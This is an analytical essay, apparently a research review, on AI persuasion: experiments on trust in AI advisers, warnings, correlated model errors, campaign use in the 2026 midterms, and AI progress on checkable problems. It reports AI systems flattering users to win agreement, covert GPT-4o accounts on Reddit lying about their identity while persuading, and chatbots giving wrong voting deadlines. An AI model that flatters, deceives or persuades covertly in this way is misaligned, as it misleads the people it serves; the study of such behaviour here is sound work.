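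### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, 263 online participants took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback after each conversation. Across all five conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the participant and adviser agreed from the start.

People also adjusted their trust to the adviser's past accuracy more when the adviser was an AI. In the final conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. One likely reason is that human advisers often explained correct answers badly, so learning that they had been right gave listeners little reason to trust their judgement. When arguing for the truth,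 humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

Arguing for the true answer helped human advisers more clearly than it helped GPT-5. In the final conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's 15-point gap fell just short of statistical significance, and the study had too few participants to rule out that the human and GPT-5 gaps are the same size. If the difference is real, it would support the worry that better persuaders depend less on being right.

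Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with successful persuasion. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant came to agree were about 2.5 times as high, controlling for how the participant opened the conversation. The use of flattery wasn't randomized, so it may not have caused the agreement. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 used it in 8% of comparable conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

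People who scored higher on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The effect was small: the adviser's success rate fell by about four percentage points for each standard deviation increase on the scale. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. A willingness to work through the argument seems to have helped more than background knowledge.

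### Does it help to have something at stake?

The participants in these experiments had little reason to be careful. Most were students at one American university, they earned nothing for being right, and they interacted with the adviser five times in a single sitting. Someone who uses an assistant for months and suffers the consequences of its mistakes might learn more.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that had secretly been set to be right or wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer made them somewhat better at rejecting the chatbot's mistakes, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

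Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their model nearly always got these wrong. In one of their five experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1% and correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people with the AI still got only 17% right, compared with 33% for people without it.

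These results show that a fluent answer can lead people away from saying "I don't know", which is the best available answer to many contested questions. They don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong.

### Do warnings help?

A warning might teach people when to trust an AI adviser faster than experience does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested two warnings with 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views. The general warning was that language models can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The specific warning added which side this model would argue for.

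Across two experiments, warnings cut persuasion by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. In the experiment that tested both a general and a specific warning, the general one reduced persuasion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. These estimates are imprecise, so the specific warning's advantage may be larger, but the general warning seems to achieve most of the same reduction.

Telling people only that they are talking to an AI has no comparable effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already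 knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no information. The EU has required chatbot providers to disclose that users are talking to an AI since August 2026, but these results suggest that disclosing the motive would have a much larger effect. They also fit Maynard's view that people relax partly because they see no motive.

Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

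A warning could also do harm by making people ignore good advice. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI (it fell 0.8 points out of 100). But they didn't test whether warned people would discount accurate, impartial advice; every model in their experiments was set up to persuade.

This gap matters because a warning can halve persuasion without improving anyone's calibration. In the earlier example, an AI convinces a listener of 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If a warning cuts these rates to 40% and 30%, she believes fewer falsehoods and fewer truths, but the ratio is still four to three, so being convinced is no better evidence than before. To improve her calibration, the warning would have to reduce her belief in false claims by a larger proportion than her belief in true ones.

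The debunking experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand give some hope that warnings might help people learn when to trust an AI adviser. In those experiments, a warning did not detectably make accurate arguments less persuasive, but the test could have missed a drop of more than half in their effect.

### When feedback comes late or never

The feedback that worked in Jones and colleagues' study was immediate, authoritative and about one specific piece of advice. Everyday feedback is rarely that good. Someone who takes bad career advice may only find out years later, and even then can't easily tell whether the advice or bad luck was to blame. Many historical and political disputes are never settled. People are therefore likely to learn fairly quickly whether to trust an AI on train times, but much more slowly, if at all, whether to trust it on whom to vote for.

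This is an inference, because the experiments used puzzles with known answers. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over neatly to politics or ethics, where people have strong views tied to their identity. Voters may start out more suspicious than students discussing physics, or they may trust whichever AI agrees with them, but neither response would make their trust depend on the AI's accuracy.

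### Can comparing advisers replace feedback?

A person who never learns the right answer can still ask a second AI, but this helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70% of two-option questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. But if one is wrong in 80% of the cases where the other is wrong, then when they agree, they are right only 73% of the time, slightly more often than one AI alone.

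Current evidence suggests language models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

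People don't always use the disagreement that remains among AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy over one by about three or four percentage points on incomes and dating, but not significantly on reoffending. Five didn't help significantly more than one on any task.

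In the income task, when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. But when five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy. The researchers had chosen simple models that differed from each other, so people consulting several popular chatbots would probably see less disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance in how people responded to a single AI system. Seeing its parts agree made people follow it more, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions, even though disagreement was a useful sign of error.

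On a contested question, a dissenting adviser can at least show Bob that the matter is open, and perhaps make him more willing to say "I don't know", but it can't show him which adviser to trust. If every AI he consults has learned the same mistaken view, their agreement will make him more confident in it.

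## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to public life?

Nearly everyone whose mind AI changed in these studies had agreed to talk with it, usually for pay. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone to listen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By November 2026, AI had beaten champion debaters in text conversations, and the US had held midterm elections in which any campaign could have used similar models. Yet large effects on people's opinions outside experiments are hard to find.

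### The case that it doesn't

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes Altman's prediction and looks for signs of it in elections and on social media. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. If the ads had won voters over late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that had chatbots text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations described five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operators had ChatGPT write the replies.

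Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people trust it by default. A canvasser at the door has none of these advantages. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That part of the explanation is weaker, because GPT-4 Turbo also reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people with entrenched views.

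Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts the experimental results but thinks that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. These obstacles would also slow a health service that wanted to use a chatbot to persuade people to stop smoking. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but not dramatic, and most of the remaining cost is presumably for getting people to read the AI's messages, since generating them costs very little.

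In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But in one of Linch's examples, AI succeeded outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of real users, and they lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The people they persuaded hadn't signed up for an experiment, but they had asked strangers for counterarguments. This fits the view that AI persuaders are limited mainly by the lack of an audience.

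### From a conversation to an election

Suppose a campaign's AI shifts everyone it talks to by 5 points on a 100-point scale. If 2% of voters hold the conversation and half the shift survives the month until the election, average opinion moves by

5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

To move the average by a full point, the campaign would have to hold the conversation with 40% of voters.

Even 2% is optimistic for text messages. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns. He says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5–2% of the people contacted. With the 1.7% reply rate that Tadepalli cites, the share would be at most 0.34%, and the shift in average opinion would fall below 0.01 points. Tadepalli describes the 10–20%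 as staying for an hour or more, which is much more demanding than exchanging ten texts. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, a company called Convos texted more than a million voters and got more than 10,000 conversations, or about 1%. The candidate it supported won by a large margin, but that is poor evidence that the texts mattered.

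Texting also takes away much of what made AI persuasive. Convos has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, because people don't read long political texts. In the expert contests, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length.

Campaigns may get better at engaging voters. It is even easier to record whether someone replies to a text than whether they changed their mind, so trial and error should improve opening lines quickly. But every campaign can do the same, and voters have limited attention, so a line that works in September may look like spam by late October.

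Rival messages reduce the effect further. In most experiments only one side presents its case, but in an election the other party can buy the same model. If that party reaches 1% of voters and is equally persuasive, the net shift in the example halves to 0.025 points. If it reaches 2%, the two efforts cancel out.

The assumption that half the shift survives a month is also generous, since between a third and two fifths of it did in the political experiments. A campaign can avoid this problem by holding its conversations in the final week before the vote. Fading is a bigger obstacle for anyone trying to change public opinion permanently.

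Finally, a change of opinion affects an election only if it changes votes. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 25 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent, so a 5-point shift matters mainly among people near the middle. Those people also have to turn out, and ordinary campaign texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). The best evidence that AI can change behaviour is the experiment in which it raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Linch objects that the donations were only fractions of a pound.

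### What the midterm spending shows

The $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The group found less than $50,000 in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports a projected total of $10.8 billion for the election cycle, which would put AI-generated ads at about 1.7% of political ad spending. Even if those ads had worked as well as any others, nobody could have seen their effect in the national results.

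Most of this money also didn't pay for the kind of persuasion the experiments tested. The ads used AI to make images, from deepfakes of famous politicians to minor touches that a viewer might not notice. One ad maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Cheaper video doesn't necessarily make a campaign's argument more convincing, and viewers can't ask a television ad for evidence.

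Republican losses are weak evidence against AI persuasion, because the party might have lost by more without the ads. The polling miss is slightly better evidence, because it counts against a late swing of several points toward the side that used AI most. But nobody should have expected a swing that size from 1.7% of ad spending. The miss is also not evidence against earlier persuasion, since ads that changed minds in September would have changed what those people told pollsters in October.

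NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that strategists interviewed after the election thought the AI ads hadn't worked. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details of the ads. Impressions like these come mostly from the clumsiest examples. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found AI ads by following news coverage, searching for disclaimers and watching for visuals that looked AI-generated. Both the researchers and the programmer could easily miss an unlabeled ad that looks like ordinary film.

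The reply rates to campaign texts are the most useful evidence for Tadepalli's claim that campaigns struggle to get AI persuaders heard, because they measure that difficulty in a medium where an AI can hold a conversation. They don't show what happens when voters start the conversation themselves.

### Assistants people already use

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his political beliefs and asked how the candidates compared. No campaign had to get his attention, because he went to the chatbot himself. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and voters told NPR they found them especially useful for minor races that get little news coverage.

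Relatively few people were using chatbots for election information before the midterms. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) puts the share at 8% of adults in mid-October. Two in five of those wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. These figures measure use rather than influence, since someone who consults ChatGPT may vote as they would have after an ordinary web search.

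They suggest that assistants could matter more than campaign chatbots even if each conversation changed much less. Suppose the popular assistants all leaned slightly toward one party, enough to move each person who consulted them by one point just before voting. If 8% of voters consulted them, average opinion would move by 0.08 points, and if 20% did, by 0.2. Both are larger than the campaign's 0.05, although each conversation has only a fifth of the initial effect. No rival message would cancel the lean unless another assistant leaned the other way. This is only an illustration. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but a lean could arise unintentionally from the sources an assistant draws on.

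Campaigns have begun trying to influence those sources. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who learned that chatbots often told voters his race didn't exist. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that chatbots would find the race. Consultants now advise candidates to get themselves onto Wikipedia and Reddit as well. Voters probably ended up better informed in this case, but a less scrupulous candidate could use the same method to spread a flattering account. A voter who ignores every campaign text might still read that account in an assistant's answer. The opportunity is greatest in small races, where assistants have little else to find. Those races can be decided by a few hundred votes, and pollsters rarely cover them.

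An assistant can also affect an election without persuading anyone. If it causes a voter to miss a deadline, no measure of persuasion would register the lost vote. In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could, for example, make someone miss a deadline. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit got comparable results on the web.

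Companions that people talk to every day are harder still to assess. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, but calls for more research on long-term influence and dependency. The short experiments reveal little about the influence Barnes described, which builds up over hundreds of hours. Journalists and watchdogs can't easily monitor these conversations either, because only the user sees them, as Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out.

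Average opinion could also stay the same while individuals change. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a user's leaning, leaving the user more confident but not much better informed. If this happened equally on the left and the right, the shifts would cancel out in polling averages. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is evidence against this, since talking to a sycophantic model moved people away from their initial leanings on average, but they tested single conversations, not months of use.

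### Evidence that could settle it

The 0.05-point shift in the worked example is far too small for ordinary methods to detect. Suppose opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30. If a campaign texted one random group of voters and left another alone, it would need about 5.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It would be better to randomize people only after they reply. The campaign could assign half of them to an AI that argues for its candidate and half to one that only discusses, say, where to vote. The expected difference between these groups after a month is 2.5 points, and about 2,300 people in each would be enough to detect it, plus extra to allow for those who ignore the follow-up survey. Multiplying the result by the share of voters who reply would give the effect on the electorate. Vector Political said in July that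 it had already held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in 2026, so there are enough people for such a test. The obstacle is that campaigns would have to hold half their conversations without trying to persuade anyone. Researchers could also check public records to see whether people in each group voted, though they would have to rely on people's own reports of whom they voted for.

AI companies are best placed to find out whether persuasion by general assistants carries over to public life. They could give consenting users different versions of a model in the weeks before an election and survey them afterwards. Outside researchers could instead pay a random half of a group of regular users to stop asking AI about politics for a month. Either study should record which side people favour, how confident they are, and how many checkable facts they get right, because average opinion alone would not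 show whether people had grown surer of what they already thought. Studies of AI companions would need to make the same kind of comparison over a year or more.

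## How fast is AI improving at finding and conveying the truth?

In 2026, AI became far better at answering questions whose answers a computer can check. There is much less evidence on whether people are better informed as a result.

### Proofs and calculations

In mid-2025, AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that by December 2026 they had become superhuman at solving open problems. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge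 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

The results extend well beyond the famous cases. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching enough candidates. Each result took about three hours of the computing power that ordinary ChatGPT Pro users get, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven.

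AI has improved just as fast on less glamorous work, such as physics calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that the model was right and the specialists' own solutions contained the mistakes.

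### A training signal that needs no rater

In Barnes's example, a persuasive conversation cost about $3 and an expert's check cost $50, but a formal proof needs no paid judge. Mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that requires every step to follow from earlier steps or from a library of proved results. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to referee by reading. Yet other people could run the check within hours, and a day after the announcement the organisations that maintain Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*.

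Checking a proposed answer can be easy even when nobody knows the right one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with a program that can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a laptop can check one in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

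When developers use checks like this as rewards in reinforcement learning, only computing power and the supply of problems limit how many scores they can generate. That number can match or exceed the number of opinion ratings that a persuasion developer could buy. The scores also track truth more closely. In the selection model, a judge's score was truth plus appeal, but here the appeal term disappears because a confident tone doesn't raise the score of a proof with a missing step.

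A model can't learn from pass-or-fail marks on a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets the same mark. By contrast, when an opinion moves only from 50 to 52, a persuader can still learn which argument worked slightly better. Developers who use pass-or-fail marks therefore need problems that the model finds hard but can sometimes solve.

A check also tests only what someone wrote it to test. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some were valid proofs of the wrong statement, because someone had mistranslated the original problem into Lean. In physics, a correct final number doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is valid. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 theoretical physics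 problems, was designed partly with this weakness in mind.

Many of OpenAI's October results also lacked a full computer check. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 problems, or 34%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. That is a low failure rate for new mathematics, and it suggests that models trained on tasks that can be checked stay fairly reliable when they write ordinary prose proofs.

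### Choosing experiments and predicting results

In most of science, finding an answer requires an experiment, and someone must decide which one to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model makes that decision on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Every attempt used the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison.

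Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models were still worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck, a skill that bears directly on finding the truth. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held.

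Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting. They took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each one's score, given the results of the experiments before it. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same run, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by the size of a typical change. Guessing that the last score would repeat gives an average error of 0.608. Because identical experiments vary randomly, no forecaster could get below about 0.211. Models have closed half the gap between those two numbers, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

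That progress is steady but much slower than in mathematics, and it comes from forecasts that a computer can check within hours. For slower questions, such as those about elections and wars, developers can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training text ends, but the number of such questions is limited by how many recent events have known outcomes.

### Does the skill carry over to open-ended work?

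In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

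The physics results are consistent with this. Chandra and colleagues asked why agents that calculate so well hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They argue that calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to suggest problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and agents stuck on a problem are poor at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. They couldn't quantify these impressions, and they say other researchers may have had different experiences.

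Data from inside AI companies also suggest that tests with clear-cut answers overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 and 41 times too long, and the gap had widened between June and October. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which extends a trend beyond the tasks it was based on. AI's performance on real work also improved over those months, but more slowly than forecast.

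The best evidence that skill does carry over comes from a variation on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn took four of their tasks and hid the scoring method from the models, which is closer to ordinary research, where nobody hands out a reliable measure of success. Hiding it roughly halved efficiency. But it did so for an older and a newer model alike:

| Model | Efficiency with the score visible | Efficiency with the score hidden |
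|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement | 8 times | 9.5 times |

A value of 1 means matching the best expert, who could see the score. Opus 5.0 kept its entire lead over Opus 4.5 when the score was hidden. It would probably have lost most of that lead if models were learning only to raise a score they could see. Without a score, both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built these from public data that it judged similar to the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Answering open-ended questions requires the same skill of building a good check where none exists.

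With only four tasks, the true ratios could be quite different. The tasks also had right answers, though the models couldn't see them. TasteVal is therefore evidence that skill spreads from questions that can be checked quickly to questions whose checks are slow or hidden. It is much weaker evidence about questions that nobody could ever grade. Yudkowsky, who isn't inclined to underestimate AI, made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

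The models' lack of original ideas is weaker evidence for the chasm than it might appear. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions by novelty. None contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions did either. On problems of this size, the experts also seem to work by recombining known methods.

Narayanan, writing separately, accepts that agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgement could be overcome in the near future. He thinks a deeper difficulty is that people can easily see when researchers produce more, but can tell only in retrospect whether a field has advanced, so they optimise for output. Better models wouldn't remove that problem, because the people directing them still couldn't measure progress as it happens.

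### From the model's answer to the reader's belief

A correct answer helps people only if they can understand it, and some of the mathematical results are hard to understand. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are buried, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of a Guardian article. She notes that developers train the models to find answers, not to help people understand them. But when Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with AI in July, mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A huge advance on Hadamard matrices followed a month later, with no indication of how it had been achieved.

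In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. So an unexplained proof is less useful than an explained one, even though a proof checker scores them the same. Developers have no automatic way to check the explanation.

People may disbelieve a claim even when it can be verified with certainty. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in it. Singal describes how accounts with large followings spread her claim, and how she repeated it after Lean's maintainers had declared the proof correct. Sceptics who wanted the proof to be false believed her, even though it was unusually easy to verify.

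About 14% of chatbots' answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated in the October test that NPR reported, even though facts such as registration deadlines are easy to check. Results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. ChatGPT gave a wrong or outdated answer about one time in ten, Copilot one in four and Claude one in three, though some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers. Since all these companies have models that can read a web page correctly, the differences suggest that much of the problem lies in how developers connect a model to current official sources.

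Other election tests found more errors, and their results differ on which chatbot is worst. In a study by the start-up Forum AI, reported in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, almost 40% of answers contained at least one factual error. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave Pennsylvania voters a deadline for requesting a postal ballot that was a week too late. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes a test by Demos, a British think tank, during Scotland's 2026 election. Errors, including wrong election dates and invented candidates, appeared in 34.1% of responses overall and 46.2% of ChatGPT's. The October test found clear factual errors in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Because the tests used different questions and different standards for errors, their results can't be combined to show a trend. They do show that AI can solve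 research problems and still make frequent mistakes on simple facts that vary by place and year.

When a model does have the right answer, a good deal is still lost on the way to the user. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and argues for whatever it believes as persuasively as Claude did in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where people scored 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. People who consult the adviser would then score

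0.7 × 82.4 + 0.3 × 55.1 ≈ 74%

If the adviser's accuracy rises 28 points to 98%, its users score about 82%, a gain of less than eight points. With the figures from Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems, the same improvement raises users' scores by about 11 points. Both calculations assume that a model's honest mistakes are as convincing as the wrong answers these researchers assigned, which may be too pessimistic if honest models express doubt when they are unsure.

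Improvements in AI accuracy don't have to be lost before they reach users. Conversations with an accurate AI have shifted people's belief in conspiracy theories they had held with some conviction. But when much of the improvement is lost, benchmark scores can rise sharply while the people using the models become only slightly better informed.

### Can the two rates be compared?

Benchmark scores don't provide a common scale for truth-finding and persuasion, and TasteVal shows how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the choice of measure. The best models' advantage has been doubling every three months when measured by computing time, but only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by the quality of the final result in the same runs. One probable reason is that progress slows during a run, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many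 hours sooner. Someone could use the first figure to argue that truth-finding is improving faster than persuasion, or the second to argue that it is improving more slowly.

Models overtook human experts at solving open problems and at persuading people in text conversations within about a year of each other. By this rough measure, neither ability is clearly ahead, but the comparison doesn't measure how fast either is improving.

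A better unit is the odds that a person gives a particular answer. Odds avoid the ceiling that percentages run into: moving from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does moving from 90% to 95%. In the quiz, people answering alone had odds of 2.36 to one of being right. With Claude arguing for the right answer these rose to 4.68 to one, almost exactly double. The same calculation for the other persuaders, using the quiz results reported earlier, gives:

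| Persuader | Odds of the right answer, when arguing for it | Odds of the wrong answer, when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | × 1.99 | × 1.92 |
| Paid humans | × 1.51 | × 1.42 |
| DeepSeek v3 (different questions) | × 1.7 | × 2.2 |

On this scale the truth advantage almost disappears for Claude and for humans, and reverses for DeepSeek. So the larger advantage in the earlier count of corrected and spoiled answers probably came mostly from what people already knew. These are averages over questions of varying difficulty, so small differences between the columns mean little.

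Researchers could use this unit to compare the two rates of progress directly. They would give several generations of models the same questions and the same kind of listeners. To measure persuasion, they would assign each model an answer to argue for and record how much it multiplied the odds of that answer. To measure help, they would let each model work out its own answer and record how much it multiplied the odds that people ended up right.

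The two numbers wouldn't be independent. An adviser that is always right but only as convincing as Claude was in the quiz can at most double people's odds of being right. To help them more, it would have to become more persuasive. But becoming more persuasive does harm if the adviser is right less often than its listeners. If it is right 60% of the time and becomes convincing enough that everyone adopts its answers, people who would have scored 70% alone will score 60%.

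## What happens on questions nobody can check?

In philosophy, ethics and long-range strategy, nobody can count how often an adviser is right. These subjects are the strongest case for the claim that AI will become better at persuading people than at helping them find the truth. A paid rater can report being persuaded about free will as easily as about taxes, so Barnes's $3.33 conversation costs the same in philosophy as anywhere else. But no expert can be hired to check whether the argument was correct.

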